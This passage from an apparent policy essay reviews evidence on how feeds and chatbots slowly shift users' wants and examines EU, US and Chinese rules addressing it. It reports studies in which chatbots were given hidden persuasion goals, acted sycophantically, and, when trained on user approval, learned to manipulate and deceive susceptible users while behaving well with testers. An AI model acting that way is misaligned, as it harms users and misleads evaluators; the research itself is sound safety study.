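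It isn't clear whether tastes would change more or less than political opinions do. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty stayed the same because it is rigid, while views on current events are easier to change. A preference for singing over watching may be less rigid than party loyalty, and a feed can show Ruth far more about kitchens than about politics. But a less rigid preference might also return quickly once she started doing something else. Moving her feed into a higher tier on this evidence would require extrapolating from seven weeks to a year, and from opinions about Ukraine to a love of singing.

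## What is known about chatbots and companions

Suppose Ruth also starts using a chatbot. She used to phone her sister to ask how long to roast a chicken or whether to complain about a neighbour's dog. Now she asks the chatbot, and its answers are good. A year later the sisters seldom speak, and when something upsets Ruth, she tells the chatbot first. A reviewer who read every reply would approve them all, just as a moderator would approve the videos.

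Li and colleagues argue that influence may build up more readily in conversation than in a feed. A feed mostly selects from existing videos, whereas a chatbot writes each reply for one person, so if Ruth rejects one argument it can offer her another. A feed has to infer her interests from what she watches, but she tells the chatbot directly that she feels guilty about the choir, and a chatbot with memory can use that remark next week. Because she asks it about work, money and family, what it infers from one subject can affect its advice on another. Li and colleagues call this feedback-loop tightening.

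They offer it as a hypothesis about what the technology makes possible, and they don't claim that anyone has measured a chatbot's influence against a feed's. The same features could also help Ruth, since a chatbot that interprets her objection correctly can change its replies. Their Trajectory Neglect Thesis depends only on the weaker point that acceptable single replies aren't evidence about a year of use. Memory settings and instructions can change how the same model behaves from one session to the next, so they say a company should report which setup it tested. Private conversations are also harder to check than public posts, because usually only the user and the company can read them.

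Several trials have followed people through weeks of conversation with chatbots. Some measured dependence, meaning that people miss the chatbot or struggle to do without it. Others measured beliefs, and a few came close to measuring what people want. Someone can depend on a chatbot she would rather not use, so evidence of dependence isn't evidence of a preference shift.

### Dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the larger trials, run by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. Neither the mode nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional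 dependence or problematic use, though the first version of the paper, from March 2025, had reported some benefits from voice. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so people who were already struggling may have talked to it more.

The trial by Fang and colleagues was a weak test of long-term influence. It had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the researchers couldn't measure the effect of using one versus not using one. Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes of use a day, barely more than the minimum.

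Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, changed the chatbot's character more directly. They trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers can add to a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user, or subtract to make it colder. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and shows a personal interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday.

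People's enjoyment and attachment moved in opposite directions. In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster for the relationship-seeking ones. The rise isn't good evidence of slow accumulation, because most of it came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

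The evidence on reliance is better. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or politics with a chatbot. They measured reliance by how much people wanted to take problems to the chatbot between sessions and how much they used its advice. The emotional group scored 7.2 points higher after one week and 10.1 after four. The gap in how comfortable people felt disclosing personal information grew from 4.2 points to 9.3. If the retention model fits these figures, daily retention was about 0.84 for reliance and 0.93 for disclosure, and both gaps grew most of the way to their limits within the month. These are rough estimates from two measurements each, but they suggest effects that build up over weeks and then level off.

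The trial also tested one part of Li and colleagues' hypothesis by giving some participants a chatbot that could draw on their earlier conversations. They noticed this, rating its memory at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 in the other group. They also saw it as slightly more of a friend, but memory made no difference to most outcomes. A month may be too short for memory to matter much, since a chatbot that Ruth has confided in for three years has far more to draw on.

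Some evidence points the other way. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming. In a simple comparison, a trial of this size could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, and most effects in the bigger trials were smaller than that. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that companions are unusually addictive.

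### Changes in what people want

Kirk and colleagues also asked participants how much they wanted to seek out AI companionship in future. After four weeks, people who had talked to a relationship-seeking version scored 5.8 points higher than those who had talked to a cold one, after adjusting for their initial answers. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the same question a month later. The difference was 1.3 points, indistinguishable from zero.

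This pattern would follow from premises 2 and 3. If 20 conversations had contributed equally and nothing had worn off, each would have added about 0.3 points. The margin of error on the 5.8 points was about ±2.6, so no trial of similar size could have detected the effect of one conversation. But the single-conversation result would look the same if the effect had been larger and then faded. The researchers also asked this question only at the beginning and end of the month, so most of the change might have come in the first few days. People's view of the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool did settle within about a week.

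A change in belief might also strengthen someone's wish for AI companionship. For example, a person who discovers that a chatbot can talk sensibly about her divorce may want to use one again.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tended to agree with them and affirm their views, and others did so with a neutral chatbot. Both groups were more inclined to ask friends and family for advice than to ask the AI, but on a seven-point scale the gap was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group.

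That difference appeared early and persisted, with no sign of steady growth. In the retention model, an effect that reaches nearly its full size within a week has a daily retention of about 0.7 or less, so half of it would disappear within two days of stopping. Alternatively, people may have learned in their first conversations how understanding the chatbot was, and they might still remember that after they stop. The trial ended after three weeks, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

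People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, although they spent as much time with others. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute much of this to people comparing the AI with the people in their lives. Those who used the neutral chatbot felt clearly better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, but this difference almost disappeared in the sycophantic group. Ruth might similarly come to find her sister tiring because her sister sometimes tells her she is wrong.

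Participants felt more understood by the AI over the three weeks. The software erased the chat history after each conversation, so the AI's memory of earlier chats can't explain the increase.

Another of their experiments raises a problem for premise 2. After one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, people expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. The effect was 0.18 standard deviations, about as large as the three-week effects on advice-seeking and social satisfaction. The measures differ, so the comparison is loose, but a single conversation can evidently have a detectable effect.

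### Changes in belief

The largest of these studies tested one conversation per person. Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, a hidden goal of steering people towards one option, sometimes with instructions to use manipulative tactics and sometimes without. A control group read cards with arguments slanted the same way. Participants in Britain, the United States and India each worked on one of three tasks:

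- In the policy task, they considered a proposal such as reforming farm subsidies in India, and could then offer to sign a petition and donate part of a bonus.
- In the finance task, they divided imaginary money between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then stake part of a bonus on their choice.
- In the health task, they compared two invented food supplements, and could then give up part of a bonus for a trial supply.

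Participants thought the petitions, investments and trials were real. In finance, both versions of the chatbot changed beliefs more than the cards did and made people more willing to stake their money. In policy, both versions changed beliefs and raised interest in petitions but had no significant effect on donations. In health, the version told to manipulate reversed more opinions than the cards did, but the version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening opinions people already held. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries.

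Conversation can influence people more than fixed text with the same slant, which somewhat supports the part of Li and colleagues' hypothesis about generated replies. But the advantage depends on the subject. Manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of policy-task replies when the researchers asked for them, and in 8.8% when they didn't.

Participants gave their final answers straight after the conversation, so the experiments can't show whether the new beliefs lasted even a day, or whether a second conversation would have added to the first. Akbulut and colleagues also didn't test companionship or highly personalised persuasion. A participant who switched supplements after hearing about side effects still wanted the same thing, such as better sleep.

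Records of real use have a similar limitation. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, without reading them directly. They looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs or lead users to hand over their value judgements or act against their values. The most common severe problem was potential distortion of beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution. It occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

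Even so, if the rate were one in a thousand for everyone, someone who had three conversations a day would have a 67% chance of at least one such conversation within a year. But the problems were concentrated in personal subjects such as relationships, so a few users may have many such conversations while many users never have any. Privacy rules limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they couldn't follow anyone across conversations. They argue that distortions compound, because people who act on false beliefs end up in situations that reflect those beliefs, but didn't measure this.

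Some conversations ran to more than a hundred exchanges, so influence could also accumulate within a single transcript. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner and sent its messages nearly word for word. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted and felt that the words weren't their own, which harmed them even though their values had stayed the same.

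### When AI edits what people tell each other

AI can also shift opinions by changing what people write to each other. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to improve or draft posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models tended to push posts in one direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism.

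Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled a social network in which opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). At each step, a person's opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, with weight λ, and the edited opinions of the people who influence her, with weight 1 − λ. Editing keeps a share m of the writer's opinion and replaces the rest with the AI's own leaning. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced across the network, the average opinion eventually shifts by:

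one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

The one-off bias is how far a single round of editing moves the average post. Suppose the average opinion is 0.40, the AI leans towards 0.80, m is 0.9 and λ is 0.1. One round of editing moves the average post by 0.04, but the average opinion ends up 0.19 higher. The process follows the retention model, with r = m(1 − λ), or 0.81 per step. In simulations on data from a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

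The model fits premise 2 well, because nobody checking one polished post would see much wrong with it. But people's original opinions never change in the model, so the average would drift back if the editing stopped. Much of the accumulation also happens between people, and opinions about gun control are different from wants. The simulations show that a small bias could grow this way, but nobody has yet tested whether it does among real users.

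### Training on users' approval

The trials so far have studied how chatbots affect people, regardless of how companies trained the chatbots. Training a chatbot on users' approval could give it an incentive to influence users in order to get good ratings, rather than more viewing time.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) describes language models trained by reinforcement learning to earn positive feedback, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else. A tester who tried such a chatbot as 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including no susceptible user and so seeing nothing wrong.

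This early result can't show how many real people are susceptible, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. The manipulation was also extreme enough that someone who read the right conversation could have spotted it, so the result is a better illustration of the incentive than of premise 2.

Later work with real people suggests approval is a poor guide to what is good for users. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got more positive ratings than average. They also tested a preference model, software that companies use in training to predict which replies people will like. Although it was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, it sometimes scored the more harmful option higher. In Ibrahim and colleagues' work, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose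 to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

Kirk and colleagues also note that companies usually collect ratings after single interactions, when relationship-seeking chatbots are most appealing, so training on these ratings overestimates how much people will like such chatbots later. A company could correct this by measuring satisfaction after a month. Measuring return visits instead might make the problem worse, because people's wish for AI companionship rose even as their enjoyment faded.

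Sharma and colleagues also found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why. The models may have changed, different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have come to trust the AI more.

### How long the effects last

The best evidence about lasting effects comes from people who stopped using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of them (84%) used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person. The difference in daily social contact grew over the two weeks. Mood and general well-being didn't change.

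Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations and showed no sign of fading. The two-week group said they were still using AI less, though activity logs showed no clear difference. About three in ten participants didn't answer the final survey. Everyone in the study had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who depend on it heavily may respond differently.

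Some participants said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking the AI. This is close to what happened to Ruth and her sister. People who had used ChatGPT for longer also had larger reductions in loneliness, while minutes of use per day made no difference. That would fit an influence that builds up over months or years, but early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. The result also suggests, encouragingly, that a short break can reverse some of the effect.

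All of this could happen without a change in what Ruth wants. She may still prefer talking to her sister to chatting with an AI but have fewer reasons to call, so an assessor who measured only preferences would miss the loss.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026), the longest study, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and 439 of them answered again about a year later. Those who used chatbots more for companionship tended to have lower well-being later, in part because they had less contact with people. Participants chose how much to use companions, so the isolation may have come first, and almost two-thirds of the original group didn't return. Li and colleagues cite studies of short-term relief from loneliness, which don't contradict this finding because a companion could cheer someone up every evening and still leave her with fewer friends after a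 year.

Premise 3 therefore has somewhat better support for chatbots than for feeds. Randomised trials show that reliance on a chatbot can grow over a month of repeated conversation, and that one effect of giving up AI lasted for two weeks after the break ended. But the premise requires a large and lasting change, and the effects in these trials are mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, or a few points out of 100. There is even less evidence that wants change, mainly a stronger wish for AI companionship after four weeks and a small shift in whom people would ask for advice. Kirk and colleagues could test the premise much more directly by asking their participants the same questions again a year after the last conversation.

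## Rules that address accumulated influence

A regulator could agree that risk tiers miss slow influence and still leave the tiers unchanged. If another part of the law already covers a feed that harms people over a year, moving the feed to a higher tier would add paperwork but little protection. Several rules address harm that builds up, but their drafters mostly had health, money and elections in mind, and a change like Ruth's involves none of these.

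### The case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must look for and reduce "systemic risks" in their services, including risks from their recommender systems. The listed risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

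A company has this duty because of its size, regardless of how much harm a single recommendation could do. To prove a breach, the Commission must show that the company assessed a risk badly or did too little about it, but not that the feed made any particular person ill. The duty also avoids much of the difficulty with baselines, because it requires the company, which has the data, to do the research.

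The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The February findings concerned addictive design. The Commission argued that "rewarding" people with new videos through endless scrolling could put them on "autopilot", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. It also faulted TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app. The July findings were about protecting minors.

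The third set, published on November 6, comes closest to premises 2 and 3. It concerns repeated recommendations of similar content, which may lead users through harmful sequences of videos about sadness, isolation, body image or mental health struggles (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). A single video about loneliness is usually harmless and may comfort someone. The Commission objects to the sequence, so EU law can already treat a series of individually acceptable outputs as a risk.

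None of these findings is final. TikTok called the February ones "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them. If it loses, it could be fined up to 6% of the global turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance's 2025 turnover was as high as it reportedly hoped. Meta faces similar preliminary findings from July about autoplay and infinite scroll on Facebook and Instagram, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU*.

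Ruth's feed would be much harder to challenge. Her videos are about dogs and kitchens, she isn't depressed, and she doesn't feel that she has lost control. The Commission could argue that changing her tastes without her knowledge interferes with a fundamental right, but that would be a new argument. The reported findings against TikTok concern compulsive use, children and mental health.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, worries that the EU's case against TikTok will end in quick fixes. The article draws on Amnesty International research that found TikTok's feed can lead children who watch videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content. Dittmer asks for binding rules on design, and the Commission had proposed some such rules five days before the article appeared.

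### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), dated November 11, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the act would apply twelve months after entering into force. Unlike the DSA's duty to assess risks, it would cover companies of any size, including the maker of a small companion app.

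It is also one of the first two EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026). The other is the KIDS Act, a September proposal about children online.

The key provision, Article 17, would require companies to let users turn off features that are designed to encourage compulsive use, or that the company could reasonably foresee would encourage it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Digital Fairness Act*). *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and certain interactions with AI. Press accounts of the draft, summarised in the Chinese newspaper article *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026), add notifications unrelated to the user's own activity and describe the AI interactions as ones that simulate a human relationship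 to keep people talking.

Under this definition, a regulator would have to show what a feature encourages, but not that it had harmed anyone. The Commission's stated concerns are consumers' economic interests and their mental and physical well-being, and don't include changes in what consumers want.

The less noticed Article 3(3) goes further. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that it treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that consumer law protects from unfair influence. Ruth's decision to watch another video would therefore count, even though she pays nothing. Article 10 would also ban interfaces likely to manipulate consumers or materially distort their economic behaviour. But as with the AI Act's ban on manipulation, the result could depend on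 whether a court considers one evening of use or the whole year.

The off switch would only partly help Ruth, and in December she has no wish to use it. If she turned off autoplay, she would have to tap for each new video, but the same software would still choose it. Suppose the extra effort halved her viewing, and with it the daily push on her tastes. In the earlier example with a retention of 0.98, the limit of the shift would fall from 0.5 standard deviations to 0.25, but her tastes would still move in the same direction.

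### What the critics say

Some critics think the proposal is too weak. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi), objects that it leaves users to switch off attention-maximising features themselves. The Commission considered making companies switch these features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. In its own consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal expects the switches to turn out like cookie banners, which companies made so tedious to refuse that people blamed the law.

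EDRi's *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026) proposes that a design be presumed unfair if it removes the cues that prompt people to stop or uses profiles of their emotions.

There is good evidence that defaults matter. Most people in the *Digital Addiction* experiment set a time limit when researchers guided them through it. By contrast, Allcott and colleagues note that few people use the limits that most big platforms and phones already offer, partly because companies bury them in settings menus. An off switch in the same menus would probably have little effect.

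The technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026) thinks the proposal goes too far. It argues that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause it. It adds that if a feature is addictive whenever it leads to "compulsive" or "excessive" use, books and television might be addictive too.

ITIF is right about the diagnosis, as Allcott and colleagues accept, but people can overuse something without having a disorder. Their experiment found overuse, but it tested whole apps, so it can't show whether autoplay or streaks caused it. The question about books is also fair, since a good novel can keep someone up until two in the morning. An autoplay switch could help answer it. If an app asked people plainly in the morning whether they wanted autoplay that night, and most said no, that would be evidence that the feature is more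 than engaging.

Before the proposal came out, the industry association DIGITALEUROPE argued in *Digital fairness* (2025) that existing law already covers addictive features and that the EU should enforce it. The TikTok case gives this argument some support, because the Commission brought it under a law from 2022. But that law's duty to assess risks doesn't apply to smaller companies.

The Commission estimates that the proposal would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. The reported cost to companies is €678 million a year. If lost time means time that people regret, the benefits would not include Ruth's evenings, because she does not regret them.

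### K.G.M. v. Meta

American courts have applied negligence law to the problem. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently, and awarded $6 million in damages. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., said that she had used social media compulsively since childhood. According to testimony, she used it for up to 16 hours a day as a teenager. She described body dysmorphia, depression and a period of suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers showed the court an internal Meta document from 2015 about using teenagers' psychological weaknesses to keep them on the platform, according to 张.

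Negligence law can cover harm that builds up slowly. The jury didn't have to find one post that injured K.G.M. It could consider her years of use together, which an inspector of single outputs can't do. Her lawyers also challenged the platforms' design rather than particular content.

But a plaintiff must show that the company was careless, that its carelessness contributed to her injury, and that a court can compensate her loss. A contented user has no such injury and no reason to sue. Frank could try to sue in month twelve, when he regrets the betting app, but not in month ten. Lawsuits also come after the damage, so they protect other people only if companies change their designs to avoid the next lawsuit.

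K.G.M.'s case was the first of thousands over social media addiction to reach trial, and one jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts. In June, Allcott and colleagues still described the law as unsettled, but they suggest that the threat of liability could make companies consider the harm their designs do to users.

### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. As enacted, it requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also suggest a break at least every three hours during continuing use. People injured by a violation can sue.

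The definition of these chatbots covers more than one conversation, but the reminder is based on a single conversation. A 15-year-old who confides in a companion for forty minutes every night would spend about 243 hours with it in a year and might never see a reminder. Ruth wouldn't get reminders at all because she is an adult.

The December 2025 draft of China's rules on human-like AI services would have gone further by requiring providers to assess how dependent each user was and to step in if they found signs of addiction or extreme emotion. It would also have barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact. That ban might not have covered Ruth's chatbot, which replaced many of her calls to her sister, perhaps without anyone intending it.

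A duty to assess dependence requires a company to follow the same person over time, which is necessary for detecting slow influence. It also requires the company to monitor its users' emotional lives. The company would then know which users are most dependent and therefore easiest to exploit. It could also fully comply without finding out whether people had come to prefer its chatbot to their friends.

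### Thresholds for the most capable models

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to the AI Act's duties for makers of such models. Signatories must assess four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It mentions multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

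Developers' frameworks differ widely in how they treat manipulation and persuasion. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. It covers models that could cause severe harm by substantially changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions". OpenAI had tracked persuasion as a risk category since 2023 but removed it from its framework in April 2025, saying it would deal with the problem through usage policies and other rules. Anthropic's 2025 policy set thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but not for persuasion, because the company thought persuasion was not yet well enough understood.

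Google's wording and the code's both cover more than a single reply, but neither specifies whether an evaluator should test an hour of conversation or a year. The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues at Google measured beliefs immediately after one conversation. The thresholds also concern severe, large-scale harm, usually from someone misusing a model to deceive people. A chatbot that slowly became a million people's favourite companion, with nobody trying to mislead them, would fall well outside those concerns.

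The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | What triggers it | Whose harm counts | What someone must show | Does it cover a change in wants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | More than 45 million monthly EU users | Users and the public | Poor assessment or reduction of a listed risk | Only through a listed risk, such as harm to mental health |
| Proposed Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | A feature that encourages compulsive or excessive use | Consumers | What the feature encourages, and that users can't turn it off | No, though less use may slow the change |
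| Negligence, as in K.G.M. | An injury | The person who sues | Carelessness, causation and loss | No |
| California's SB 243 | Offering a companion chatbot | Users, especially minors | A missing notice or safeguard, and an injury if a user sues | No |
| Code of practice | Making one of the most capable general-purpose models | Large populations and key decision-makers | Inadequate assessment or reduction of the risk | Mainly beliefs and behaviour |

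### The Swedish case for a gap

Kommerskollegium's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), a report from Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues that EU law can miss harms of this kind. Many design choices are minor and lawful on their own, but when they are repeated across millions of people over a long time, they may change what a population sees, prefers and does. Product safety law addresses defects and consumer law addresses unfair practices, so both may fail to cover these harms.

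The report sorts the risks into three groups. Informational risks affect the reliability of what people can learn, cognitive risks affect how they interpret it, and behavioural risks affect what they choose. In one example, a user pauses on a weight-loss video and soon sees more extreme ones, while medical advice appears less often. In another, a shopper's feed keeps showing urgent discounts and instalment plans until buying immediately seems normal. Kommerskollegium attributes the risk to the overall pattern, much as the Commission did with TikTok in November.

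Events since April have filled part of the gap. Kommerskollegium objected that the 2005 directive on unfair practices is mainly about purchases. The Digital Fairness Act would address this by counting continued use as a decision. The rabbit hole findings also suggest that the DSA can apply to sequences of content. But Kommerskollegium expected the new act to protect individual consumers' autonomy rather than address effects on society, and the published proposal matches that expectation.

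Kommerskollegium's evidence is weaker than its legal analysis. It maintains that the effects of algorithms are better established than people admit, and cites an experiment on 61 million Facebook users that tested a voting message on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections. The experiment is good evidence of a small effect on many people, but not of effects that build up within one person. Kommerskollegium also claims that large language models give broadly similar answers to everyone. That is out of date for chatbots that remember earlier conversations, such as those in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

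The risks it describes also differ from Ruth's. Kommerskollegium defines them as collective effects that don't depend on identifiable harm to any individual, and it is especially interested in markets and trade. A law that protected markets from shifts in demand might do nothing for Ruth, who stopped singing. Still, the two problems share a cause, and a regulator that required companies to measure how tastes change across a population would get much of the data needed to find cases like hers.

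Kommerskollegium asks regulators to spell out how the DSA's duty to assess risks applies to influence on behaviour, and to enforce the AI Act's rules on manipulation consistently, rather than proposing a new law. It also points out that makers of medicines, food additives and financial products must assess risks before selling them and keep monitoring them afterwards. Additives are a particularly useful comparison because food regulators set an acceptable daily intake based on the effects of eating the substance every day for life, even if one serving is harmless.

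### Regulating features instead of raising tiers

Even if there is a gap in the rules, a higher risk tier may be the wrong way to fill it. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems suit decisions such as whether to grant a loan. A rule about autoplay or streaks applies to the feature that keeps people watching, and nobody has to estimate what each user would have been like without it. Allcott and colleagues see this as an advantage of design rules over limits on who may use an app.

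Self-control problems also affect people very differently. In their model, these problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A switch lets people in the second group protect themselves and has little effect on the first, while a higher tier could make the feed worse for both. Companies will invent new features, but the proposed Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission update its rules on them without a new law.

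This approach is weak because the most important feature may be the recommender itself. A feed without autoplay, streaks or notifications could still select videos for their effect on next month's viewing. Some legislators have tried to restrict algorithmic selection directly, though mostly for children. New York's SAFE for Kids Act bars algorithmic feeds for under-18s without a parent's consent. California's legislature has passed a bill that would prohibit algorithmic recommendations to users under 16, according to MediaPost's *California Lawmakers Pass Ban On 'Addictive' Features* (2026).

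For adults, the DSA already requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. This option is most useful before a feed has changed what someone wants, when they have the least reason to think about it. Ruth could have switched in January. By December she would see no reason to, and switching might achieve little. When Gauthier and colleagues had long-time users of X turn off its algorithm, their political attitudes didn't measurably change in seven weeks.

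Feature rules therefore address how much people watch better than how watching affects them. The DSA's duty to assess risks could cover those effects, and it applies to the largest feeds whatever their tier under the AI Act. Regulators could ask the companies that run these feeds to study lasting changes in what users want, alongside addiction and depression. The duty still wouldn't cover small companion apps, and a company could satisfy the request with a user satisfaction survey unless the regulator specified what to measure and for how long.

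## How cumulative influence could be measured and graded

A company could start measuring how a feed changes what people want before anyone has used it, by simulating the users. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) worked out a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using the logs that recommenders already keep of what the software offered each user and what the user chose.

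### Simulating users before release

Their method has four steps:

1. Train a neural network to estimate a user's preferences from her earlier offers and choices. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the training rewards estimates that predict her next choice well. This relies on an assumed rule that the more she would value an item, the likelier she is to pick it.
2. Let a new recommender make offers to the simulated user. The network predicts her choice, adds it to her history and estimates the preferences that follow. Repeating this gives a path of preferences under a recommender that no real person has tried.
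3. Compare that path with changes the designers are willing to trust, which Carroll and colleagues call "safe shifts".
4. Train the recommender again with a penalty for straying from them.

The comparison values each chosen item twice. If Ruth picks a renovation video worth 9 points by the tastes the feed gave her but 4 by the trusted tastes, that choice adds 5 points to the distance. Carroll and colleagues used two trusted paths. In one, the user's tastes stay as they were at the start, and in the other they change as they would have under a feed that picked items at random.

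The method was tested on simulated users whose true preferences were known. The table shows, by three standards, how much these users valued what they chose.

| Recommender | By current tastes | By initial tastes | By random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks far ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks far ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

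Without the penalty, the far-sighted recommender got the most engagement by shifting people's tastes toward ones that were easier to satisfy. Judged by their original tastes, what people ended up choosing had slightly negative value. The penalty fixed most of this. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%, which few companies would accept voluntarily.

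A real company wouldn't know its users' true preferences and would have to rely on the network's estimates. When the researchers trained the unpenalised far-sighted recommender on simulated users of this kind, the network estimated its combined score on the three standards at 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. The network still ranked it below the penalised version, so the method looks more useful for choosing between two feeds than for deciding whether either one meets a fixed limit. The researchers designed the simulation so that steering people would be rewarded, and they don't claim real users would drift in the same way.

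The choice of baseline is the method's weakest point. Suppose that after a year Ruth's taste for watching would be 0.5 standard deviations higher with her feed, 0.45 higher with a rival app, 0.3 higher with a random feed and unchanged with no app. The feed's influence is then 0.05 compared with the rival app, 0.2 compared with the random feed and 0.5 compared with no app. Even a random feed isn't neutral, because it draws on what creators upload, and creators upload what earlier recommenders rewarded. A regulator could ask every company for two figures, one compared with no app and one compared with a simple feed without personalisation. The first would show whether the product changes people, and the second how much of the change comes from personalisation.

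The logs also leave out most of Ruth's life. They could show a move from dog videos to renovation videos, but they don't record her choices between watching videos and singing.

Chee, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, do let users turn down the recommendations and find something elsewhere. Their recommender never suggests anything harmful, but a user who rejects its suggestions may come across harmful items on her own. It tries to maximise:

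probability of a click − λ × probability of harm

Here λ is the weight on avoiding harm. Chee and colleagues proved that if tastes are fixed, this weight doesn't change the best policy, which is always to recommend whatever the user is most likely to click, because each click keeps her away from the harmful items. If tastes move towards what people consume, that policy can backfire, since a popular film that resembles the harmful ones may make those more appealing later.

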